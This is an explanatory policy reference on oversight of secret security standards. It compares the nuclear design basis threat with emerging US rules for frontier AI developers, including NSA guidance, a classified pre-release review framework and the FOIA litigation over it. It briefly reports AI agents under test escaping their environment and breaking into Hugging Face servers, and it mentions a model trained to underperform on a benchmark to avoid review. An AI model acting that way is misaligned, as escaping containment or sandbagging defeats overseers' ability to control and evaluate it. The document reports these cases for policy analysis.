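# Oversight of Security Standards That the Public Cannot Inspect

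## What is a secret security standard, and what would the public need to know about it?

A secret security standard is a set of protective requirements that a government imposes on companies or sites while keeping some or all of the text from the public. Commercial nuclear power plants in the United States operate under one. Private guards defend the plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses nuclear sites, decides how severe an attack the guards must be able to defeat. Plant security managers learn the details, but the people who live nearby do not, even though they would bear the consequences of a standard set too low. A government that wrote such a standard for AI companies would put the public in the same position.

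The case for keeping a security standard secret is that an attacker who reads it learns what the defenders have prepared for. If every plant must stop a group of a certain size carrying certain weapons, a planner who knows those figures can bring more people or a heavier weapon. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that reset the standard after the attacks of September 2001, the Commission cited operational security as its reason for withholding the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb. It also drew those figures largely from intelligence, so publishing them could reveal what the intelligence agencies know. But secrecy also benefits a regulator that has set the standard too low, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the plants or hiding a weak standard.

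The nuclear standard starts from the design basis threat, the official description of the attack that a site must be able to defeat, including the attackers' number, weapons and skills. It has been in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations since 1979. Each plant owner works out how to defeat that attack at its own site and writes plans for physical security, emergencies and guard training, which the Commission reviews and approves. The Commission bases the threat on the largest adversary that it thinks a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle, and leaves active defence against air attack to the military and other federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a background paper for members of Congress, reports that critics want the threat to include larger and more sophisticated groups of attackers.

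### Who may read the secret part

Information is classified when the government formally judges that its release would harm national security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* page lists three levels of classification, from lowest to highest: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Most of the classified information the Commission handles is either National Security Information, which officials classify under a presidential order, or Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act protects because it would help someone design, make or use a nuclear weapon.

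To read classified material, a person must be cleared, meaning that the government has vetted and approved them for that level or a higher one. They must also have a "need to know", a work-related reason for seeing that particular material. An expert with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to open a Confidential file on a plant's defences.

Classification also limits what a regulator can publish on its own authority. Some of the Commission's classified material came from other agencies, and the Commission may not declassify it without their permission. A regulator that bases its standard on intelligence from other agencies is therefore less free to explain that standard.

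Much of the information about nuclear security belongs to a separate category called Safeguards Information, which covers unclassified but legally protected details of how plants defend themselves. The Commission says this information is handled similarly to Confidential material. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, normally requires a reader to have a need to know, an FBI criminal-records check and a finding that they are trustworthy and reliable. Unauthorised disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties. The category includes the site's security plan, the size, weapons and arrival times of its response forces, and the documents that give the details of the design basis threat.

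This category lets people at a private company work with a protected standard without each of them getting a full clearance. A standard for AI companies would create the same need, since the engineers who implement it have to be able to read it.

### Four things a government can withhold

Calling a security standard "secret" is imprecise, because a government can decide separately whether to withhold the assumed threat, the required measures, the inspection results, and the existence or legal basis of the rule.

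In the nuclear case, the Commission publishes a general description of the threat in the regulation and puts specifics, such as weapons and ammunition, in restricted "adversary characteristics documents". Because these documents count as guidance, the Commission can revise them after its periodic threat reviews without amending the regulation, provided the changes stay within the published wording. This lets it respond quickly to new intelligence, but it also means that the assumed attack could become larger or smaller without public notice.

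The public also learns only the outline of the security measures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *power reactor security requirements* (2009) disclosed that the orders issued after 2001 had led to increased patrols, among other improvements, but withheld the specifics as Safeguards Information. People also disagree about how much a rule should say about measures at all. In a June 2026 press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the Commission proposed replacing decades-old prescriptive requirements, which specify the measure, with performance-based ones, which specify the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could then dramatically weaken their defences. Either way, if the published rule specifies only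 a result, and that result is defeating an attack whose details are restricted, outsiders have less to judge the rule by.

With inspections, timing matters most. The regulation protects from disclosure the parts of a report that describe an uncorrected weakness. Once the plant has corrected it, the agency may release the finding, after considering factors such as whether disclosure would expose similar plants. This seems reasonable, but it means the public knows least about a weakness while an attacker could use it.

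The public knows that the nuclear rule exists. Congress ordered the 2007 revision by statute, and the Commission published a proposal and received 919 comments on it. A government could go further and hide a rule's existence. Outsiders would then not know which agency was responsible, which law it was using or which companies the rule covered, so they would not know whom to ask about anything else.

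### Why AI companies might get such a standard

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever steals them has the model. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of that name, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimates that someone who had the weights could run a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief therefore avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

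A company can copy a model without stealing its weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones, and judged that the Chinese government likely knew, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The companies sent millions of requests to the American models, using a grey market of intermediaries to hide which country they were in and pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. The episode is evidence that foreign rivals value American models highly, but not that a state has stolen weights. A standard that protected only the weights would not have stopped the distillation.

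One reason to classify part of the standard is that public information about the attackers is poor. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, a threat description based on published incidents would be too mild. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that states pose threats no company can address alone, and they want the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI developers. Their paper is not independent support for RAND, because the two works share authors. Several of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. The claim about hidden attacks does not depend on these authors, but it does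 rest on the word of experts whose evidence outsiders cannot check.

RAND sorted defences by the attacker that they could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, including hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target and make only a moderate effort.
- SL3: organised cybercriminals, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups.
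- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions. RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop them.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. It also published 38 ways someone might reach the weights and a list of protective measures for every level, so much of this subject can evidently be discussed openly. RAND did not offer the levels as a compliance regime or settle which level a given model needs. A government would have to decide which level to require when writing a security baseline, the minimum protection that every covered company must have in place.

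### Adequate, enforced, or neither

Public assurance means that people who cannot read the standard have good reason to believe it is both adequate and enforced. The standard is adequate if following it would stop the attacks it is meant to stop. It is enforced if someone checks whether companies follow it and makes them correct their failures.

A government can enforce a secret standard that is inadequate. Suppose it wants to stop foreign spies from stealing a company's model, and its standard requires guards and two locked doors around the computers. Inspectors visit every month, test the doors and fine the company when a guard is missing. The company complies perfectly, but a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer, who copies the weights from his own desk.

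Now suppose that the standard instead allows only twenty named employees near the weights and requires a device that makes copying the weights out too slow to be practical. Those rules would have stopped the bribed engineer. But no inspector ever comes, the list of names has grown to three hundred, and the device has never been installed. The standard is adequate, but nobody enforces it. In both cases an official could truthfully announce that a strict classified standard covers the company, and a newspaper reader could not tell whether the standard was inadequate or unenforced.

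Doubts about both adequacy and enforcement have come up over nuclear plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the Commission's staff had softened some proposed changes to the design basis threat after hearing from stakeholders, including the industry, which had objected to certain weapons. Commission officials said that further analysis of intelligence explained the changes. GAO said the process made it look as though the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat, but it did not say the officials were wrong. On enforcement, GAO found that by November 2005 the Commission had run its revised force-on-force exercises, which are mock armed attacks, at about a third of the plants, so it was too early to conclude that all of them could defeat the assumed attack.

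It is harder to show that a standard is adequate than to show that it is enforced, and secrecy is only part of the reason. RAND's experts could discuss every measure on the list and still disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Publishing a standard in full would not have settled that disagreement. Enforcement, by contrast, leaves routine records of visits, failures and repairs.

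The public would also need to know roughly which class of attacker the standard assumes, and who is supposed to deal with more capable ones. The nuclear standard covers only what private guards can handle, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. If officials drew up a baseline for AI companies on the same principle, they might set it at what a company can manage, which in 2024 was below SL5. Yet the most capable states are a large part of the reason for having the baseline. To judge enforcement, the public would need to know how many sites the rules cover, how often someone tests them, and whether failures get fixed. Officials could publish all of this without revealing details such as guards' patrol routes.

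### Five tests for an overseer

The public cannot check these things, so it has to rely on somebody who can. The following sections apply the same five tests to each candidate. The tests are this reference's own and do not come from any statute or official guidance.

- Access to the secret material. Can the overseer see the standard, the intelligence behind it and the inspection findings? A clearance may not be sufficient, because someone must also accept the need to know. In the Commission's own hearings the originator of Safeguards Information, or sometimes the agency's staff, makes that decision first, and the presiding officer rules only if there is a dispute.
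- Technical competence. Can the overseer judge whether the measures would work? Reading a list of visits takes much less expertise than deciding whether SL3 defences would stop an intelligence service.
- Independence from the agency and the industry. An overseer who helped to write the standard, or who hopes to sell services to the companies it covers, has a reason to find it satisfactory.
- Power to compel correction. Some overseers can order a change or withhold money until it happens. Others can only recommend one and wait.
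- Freedom to tell the public. An overseer may reach a damning conclusion and have no lawful way to announce it, or may need the permission of the agency that it has just criticised.

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. An expert panel that reads all the secret material but cannot say anything publicly can improve the standard without giving outsiders any more reason to trust it. A critic who can speak freely but has seen none of that material can argue only from what the government chose to release.

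## Which US rules for AI companies are already kept from the public?

The United States does not appear to have a mandatory, classified security baseline for AI companies. As of early November 2026, no publicly known federal rule required frontier AI developers to protect their model weights to a secret standard. One could still exist, because officials can keep a rule's existence secret as well as its text.

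Two related measures do exist. Section 6601 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign states. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a framework for reviewing the strongest models before release. Officials have refused to publish the framework, and a lawsuit over it is testing how American disclosure law treats secret rules for AI companies.

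A third document might yet lead to a baseline. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, is addressed to cabinet secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies. It directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The duty falls on the agencies, but an agency could hardly guard a private data centre without asking something of the company that runs it, and it might well classify the request.

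### NSA guidance on theft and sabotage

Section 6601 became law on 18 December 2025. In the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), legislators gave the NSA's director the job of developing guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The director has to identify three things:

- weaknesses in advanced AI, especially cybersecurity risks and the problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by a state;
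- the parts of the AI supply chain or development process that would help a hostile state to catch up, or to tamper with American systems, if it got access to them;
- strategies for detecting such attacks, protecting against them and recovering afterwards.

The guidance under Section 6601 covers nearly the same subjects as a security baseline. It specifies the class of attacker and covers sabotage, which a standard written only to stop the theft of weights could miss. But the section puts a duty only on the NSA's director, so a developer that ignored the guidance would not break this law, and Congress provided no inspections or penalties. The director may work with companies and researchers on the text, but only if they volunteer.

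The public may never see the guidance. Congress wrote that the director "shall publish" it, but described publishing as sharing it with the agencies, research bodies and companies that the director considers appropriate, "at unclassified or classified levels". A document that went only to cleared employees at a few companies would arguably satisfy that wording. Section 6601 also sets no deadline, so the public can't tell whether the guidance is late. RAND's published list of protective measures suggests that the NSA could put much of this guidance in an unclassified version, but Congress left that choice to the director.

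### A classified test of what models can do

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Executive orders direct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, this one was prompted by the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Section 3 gave officials at the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a benchmarking process and a framework.

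The order classifies the benchmarking process, a set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set a threshold on those tests above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the president. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director therefore writes the guidance on protecting AI from spies and also decides which models are dangerous enough for the government to review.

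Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their own defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The general public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get access.

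Under its closing provision, Section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, or any other compulsory permission, for developing or releasing an AI model. The president also stated that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a citizen who wants to see the framework cannot sue under the order itself.

The benchmark measures what a model can do to other people's computers, not how well the developer protects its own, so none of this is a security baseline for companies. If a company kept a model with excellent hacking abilities on a badly defended server, the benchmark would mark the model as covered but would not detect the bad defences. The order would not apply at all to a company with equally bad defences whose model hacks poorly.

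The framework may be closer to a baseline than the benchmark is. The president's order makes the government's early access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to obtain the framework. Its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), cites press reports of a 30-day review in which the model sits in a high-security environment, all access is logged, and even the company's employees face restrictions. If those reports are right, the framework contains a temporary security standard for the most capable models. The description comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings, and it doesn't specify who would check the logs.

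A company may not feel comfortable declining to take part in the voluntary framework. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive against Anthropic under its export-control powers. *Complaint* (2026), by the non-profit Protect Democracy, says that the directive led within ninety minutes to the worldwide suspension of public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It adds that officials had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive did not rest on the voluntary framework, which officials had not yet finished, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer would know how quickly the government could act against it by other means.

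### The testing centre stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, published assessments of AI models' capabilities and relative performance until June 2026. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told it to stop publishing while agencies implemented the new order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in a story the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models and advising agencies internally. A White House spokeswoman gave no reason for the halt, but said the whole administration was working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans.

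An informal instruction was enough to end the reports because they depended on a civilian agency's habits, and the centre's agreements with companies had not guaranteed them. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre's parent institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

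By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still had no permanent leader and had not resumed publishing. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two anonymous former government officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Its defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre needs money, as it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

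Both could be right. A better-funded centre might test models more thoroughly and still tell the public nothing, and outsiders then wouldn't know if someone had softened a finding. While the centre was still publishing its reports, researchers could at least compare them with their own tests of the same models.

### A framework for invited readers

Officials finished the framework on time, at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with invited companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Only companies that are part of the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

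Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering adding them. If the leaks are accurate, even a company that has read the framework may be unsure whether its model is covered until the NSA's director decides.

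Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who chose to mention it and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found anything wrong with Astra, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

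### The dispute over publishing it

The administration has said little about why it is withholding the framework. Semafor asked the White House why and got no reply. The Daily Signal reported two defences: national security, and the fact that the document was still evolving. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information.

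These reasons make a decent case for hiding the benchmark, but a weaker one for hiding the procedure. A test of cyberattack skills could reveal which weaknesses the NSA worries about, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so escape review. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in The Daily Signal that he could see good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. By September the government was already using the framework to review models, and agencies routinely publish rules that they later revise, so the fact that the document is still evolving would justify only a short delay.

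The critics disagree about what is wrong with the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He worries that government is gaining power over business. The order's ban on compulsory licensing directly addresses this concern, but only on paper. Nobody can check whether officials respect the ban without knowing what they ask of companies and what happens to a company that refuses.

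Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CBS News that people are entitled to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. The centre and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right that asked the White House to publish the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the coalition thinks secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies, because they have seen the rules and most smaller and open-source developers have not. The administration could answer this complaint by briefing more companies without telling the public anything.

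Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, makes the broadest argument. It told the court that secret rules disable the usual checks, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, judges cannot review a decision they cannot identify, and a company shut out of early access cannot find out why. Lawmakers have made similar complaints. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), on the organisation's website, adds that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned blind trust. That last point is a political judgement that the administration would reject, but the argument about checks would apply to any administration.

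In its complaint, Protect Democracy also compares the government with the companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Protect Democracy points out that those evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The comparison is fair for the review's procedure but less persuasive for the benchmark, because a report on a past accident does not reveal how to get around a test that is still in use.

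### Asking for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The agency must release the records unless they fall under one of nine exemptions, and even then it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The Act covers some White House bodies but not the White House Office, which is made up of the president's closest staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page invites requests for that office's own records but says that it does not process requests for the White House Office. The testing centre's new reporting line therefore has some legal importance, because the public can still request the Commerce Department's copy of a finding, but the Act may not cover notes that the president's staff make about it.

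On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework's text and legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies share and fix software flaws. Another part of the president's June order required the clearinghouse.

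The organisation did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and said so in its complaint. It also asked for a quick response, arguing that companies release new models every few weeks or months and that each release goes through rules nobody can examine in time. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By the end of August, none of the four had produced any records.

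Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington (Civil Action 26-3064). Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of that month. Protect Democracy also asked for a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency identifies each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. Its earlier *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked the agencies to state how much of each document was exempt if they could not separate the exempt parts.

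The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October, the cyber director's office wrote on behalf of all four agencies to refuse everything. The agencies found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said that they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal from the letter. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and index online, and the fullest account of them is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents and lawsuits.

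| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 1 record, 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 1 record, 7 pages | 5 |
| Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 28 records, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

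The framework listed in the index is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The first email about trusted partners predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were already deciding who could have early access before they had finished the rules for deciding. Bot Mutiny found no record in the index that sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the request had asked for them.

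### What the four exemptions mean

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets, but only in records that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. A general belief that publication would be unwise is not enough. The October letter claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows an agency to withhold. The agencies cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy had itself described GOLD EAGLE as dependent on that law. The law less clearly covers the framework, which officials wrote themselves to describe a procedure. The agencies may argue that the text reveals something companies told them in confidence. The law was also due to expire on 30 September 2026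 unless Congress extended it, and it had already lapsed for about six weeks in 2025.

The agencies use Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, only for the emails and the letter. They say they drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. A company has a legitimate interest in hiding its customers from competitors. But the exemption would not obviously protect the criteria for choosing partners, which an outsider would need to spot favouritism.

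Exemption 5 protects certain internal government documents, and the agencies invoke it for legal advice, communications with the president and deliberations before a decision. The draft executive order fits this description well. The framework fits it less well if the 31 July text is final, because the protection for deliberations generally ends when the government adopts a document as its policy. The agencies evidently believe they have executive privilege, the president's right to keep advice confidential. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the other agencies do not have it.

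Protect Democracy asked which law authorises the framework and GOLD EAGLE. In response, the agencies pointed to the draft order but withheld it. The signed order is public, but it cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and the public has no official explanation of which laws those are.

### Unclassified in August, a national security secret in October

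On 3 August an unnamed White House official, asked about the framework, said that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everybody just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was not classified. The Next Web read it the same way at the time, reporting that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was only private. The president's order supports that reading, because it calls for a "classified" benchmarking process but does not use the word for the framework. Twelve weeks later the government claimed an exemption that covers only classified records.

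The two positions can be reconciled. The official may have spoken loosely or been wrong. Officials may also have classified the document after writing it, and Bot Mutiny's account gives no date for the classification. Or the seven pages may mix ordinary procedure with a few classified details, such as the threshold. If so, the agencies should be able to black out those details and release the rest, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of its design basis threat and restricts the specifics. The agencies say they cannot do this for even one page.

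The August briefing makes the later claim harder to accept. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with the invited companies, everyone present had to have a clearance and a need to know. The same applies to the emails that named trusted partners. Some staff at large AI companies may well hold clearances. Officials may also have shown the companies an unclassified version, but that version would be close to what Protect Democracy asked for.

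A judge can test these explanations. Unlike the critics, the court can read the withheld pages, which the Act allows it to do in private, and can order their release. The government has to justify each exemption, although judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. The judge would decide only whether the records are exempt, which doesn't depend on whether the framework is well designed. A full victory for Protect Democracy would show the public how the reviews work, but the NSA's threshold would stay secret.

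A real security baseline would probably be harder to obtain through a records request. If officials classified it properly from the start, never called it unclassified and showed it only to cleared staff, Exemption 1 would cover it with little room for argument, and a requester could hope for at most the unclassified outline. The agencies' position in the present case is weaker, and as of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the law allows it.

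## What can congressional committees learn, and what can they tell the public?

Congress would not have to go to court to read the framework that Protect Democracy is suing for. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act limit what the public can get, but under the Act, agencies cannot use them to withhold information from Congress. The executive branch takes "Congress" here to mean a committee or its chair acting officially, so a senator who asks alone may get no more than a citizen would. A committee that gets the document may be unable to disclose its contents.

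### The two intelligence committees

The House and the Senate each have a committee that oversees the spy agencies. A federal statute, 50 U.S.C. 3091, requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The committees can therefore learn about a secret standard without knowing to ask for it, whereas a records request works only if the requester already suspects that a document exists.

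It is less clear that the duty to report intelligence activities covers a security baseline. Spying on foreign hackers who are trying to steal model weights is plainly an intelligence activity. But when NSA staff write rules for how a company must store the weights, officials could argue that this is defensive security work, which the statute does not mention. A careful Congress would name the standard in a law and list the committees that must receive it, rather than rely on the general duty.

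For covert actions, the president may in extraordinary circumstances limit notice to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Presidents have also briefed only congressional leaders on other sensitive programmes. A security standard for companies is not a covert action, so officials would have no obvious legal basis for restricting it this way. If they did, eight busy politicians would have to judge a technical document, probably without the aides who could explain it to them.

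Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information because of their office, without the vetting that a clearance requires, but their aides need clearances. The intelligence committees employ cleared staff, meet in closed session and keep documents in secured rooms. A member who sits on neither committee may get permission to read a classified document but have no cleared aide to help with it.

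The committees can issue subpoenas, which legally require people to hand over records or testify. They also help decide how much money the agencies get, and Congress can do this in secret. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate committee reported in May, puts the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule. The schedule goes to the president and the two appropriations committees, and the president may publish it only in narrow circumstances. The public text authorises $568 million for the account that pays for managing the intelligence agencies, but the schedule includes further sums for that account. A committee that thought a security baseline was too weak could therefore hold back the programme's money without any outsider finding out.

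### Which committee would oversee the standard

Agencies answer mainly to the committees that write their laws, so the choice of author largely settles who oversees the standard.

| Who writes the standard | Main Senate committees | Main House committees |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
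| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |

An administration that can choose who writes a security standard can to some extent choose which committees oversee it. The intelligence committees have the clearances and understand how foreign spies work, but their staff are used to examining government agencies, not AI companies' data centres. The commerce and science committees know the technology industry better but generally have fewer aides with clearances. Neither group has many people who could tell whether a device for slowing down the copying of model weights would work.

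Lawmakers already have to cooperate across committees. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-driven cyber threats. It came from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They addressed it to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, who is both Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's task force on "super intelligence".

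A committee that follows formal jurisdiction can also call the wrong witnesses. The Commerce Department issued the June directive that took two Anthropic models offline. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary. The Commerce Secretary apparently mattered less. The testing centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision. If that account is right, a committee that questioned only the Commerce Department would not hear from the people who made the decision. Presidents of both parties have resisted sending their closest aides to testify.

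Under the Senate's intelligence bill, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the intelligence committees and the president a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. The bill defines AI technology to include any American-made model weights. The committees could object, but the bill gives them no veto over the licence.

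### What a reporting clause can require

Congress often attaches a reporting clause to a law, which tells an agency what to report, to whom and by when. The U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill that had not become law by January 2026, has one that fits this subject closely. The NSA's director would write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for protecting the most dangerous AI systems from theft by states and other well-funded attackers. The clause then works as follows:

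- Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the director sends the two intelligence committees a progress report, with an outline of the unfinished parts.
- Within 270 days, the director sends the same committees a final report on the Playbook.
- The final report must include an unclassified version that is suitable for companies and a version that anyone can read.
- The director may add a classified annex, a secret attachment to the report.

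Unlike Section 6601, the bill sets deadlines, so outsiders could at least see that a report was late. If Congress had put this timetable into Section 6601, the public version would have been due in mid-September 2026.

The public version might also show roughly where a company's own defences stop being enough, which is one thing the public would need to know about a baseline. The director would have to identify any levels of security that need "substantial involvement" by the government, and describe how a hypothetical project to build AI inside a highly secure government facility would work.

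The bill requires a public version but makes the classified annex optional. If the director left out the annex, the committees would get no more detail than the public, unless they demanded it separately. The director would also decide what was safe to put in the public version, and the committees would receive a report about the Playbook, not necessarily the Playbook itself. The clause does not require a second report a year later. The commerce and science committees are not on the list of recipients, so they would have only the unclassified versions.

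The bill does not create a mandatory standard, and it states that its passage on government involvement should not authorise or require any regulation or enforcement. It also exempts the director's consultations with companies and experts from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings and a balanced membership.

The 2026 Senate bill contains several AI security provisions. One would have the NSA run a three-year pilot programme for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies that supply the military or the spy agencies. The bill bars the programme from setting "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development, so the NSA could use the pilot to tell a company who is attacking it, but not to set a security baseline. Another provision would have the NSA turn what it learns from testing models into voluntary security guidance for the companies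 that made them.

The NSA would have to report on the pilot to the intelligence committees 90 days before it ended, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. The unclassified report could lawfully be published, but no one would have to publish it, so the public might wait almost three years and still not see it. The bill also requires a separate, classified report on new ways the spy agencies plan to use AI, but does not require a public version.

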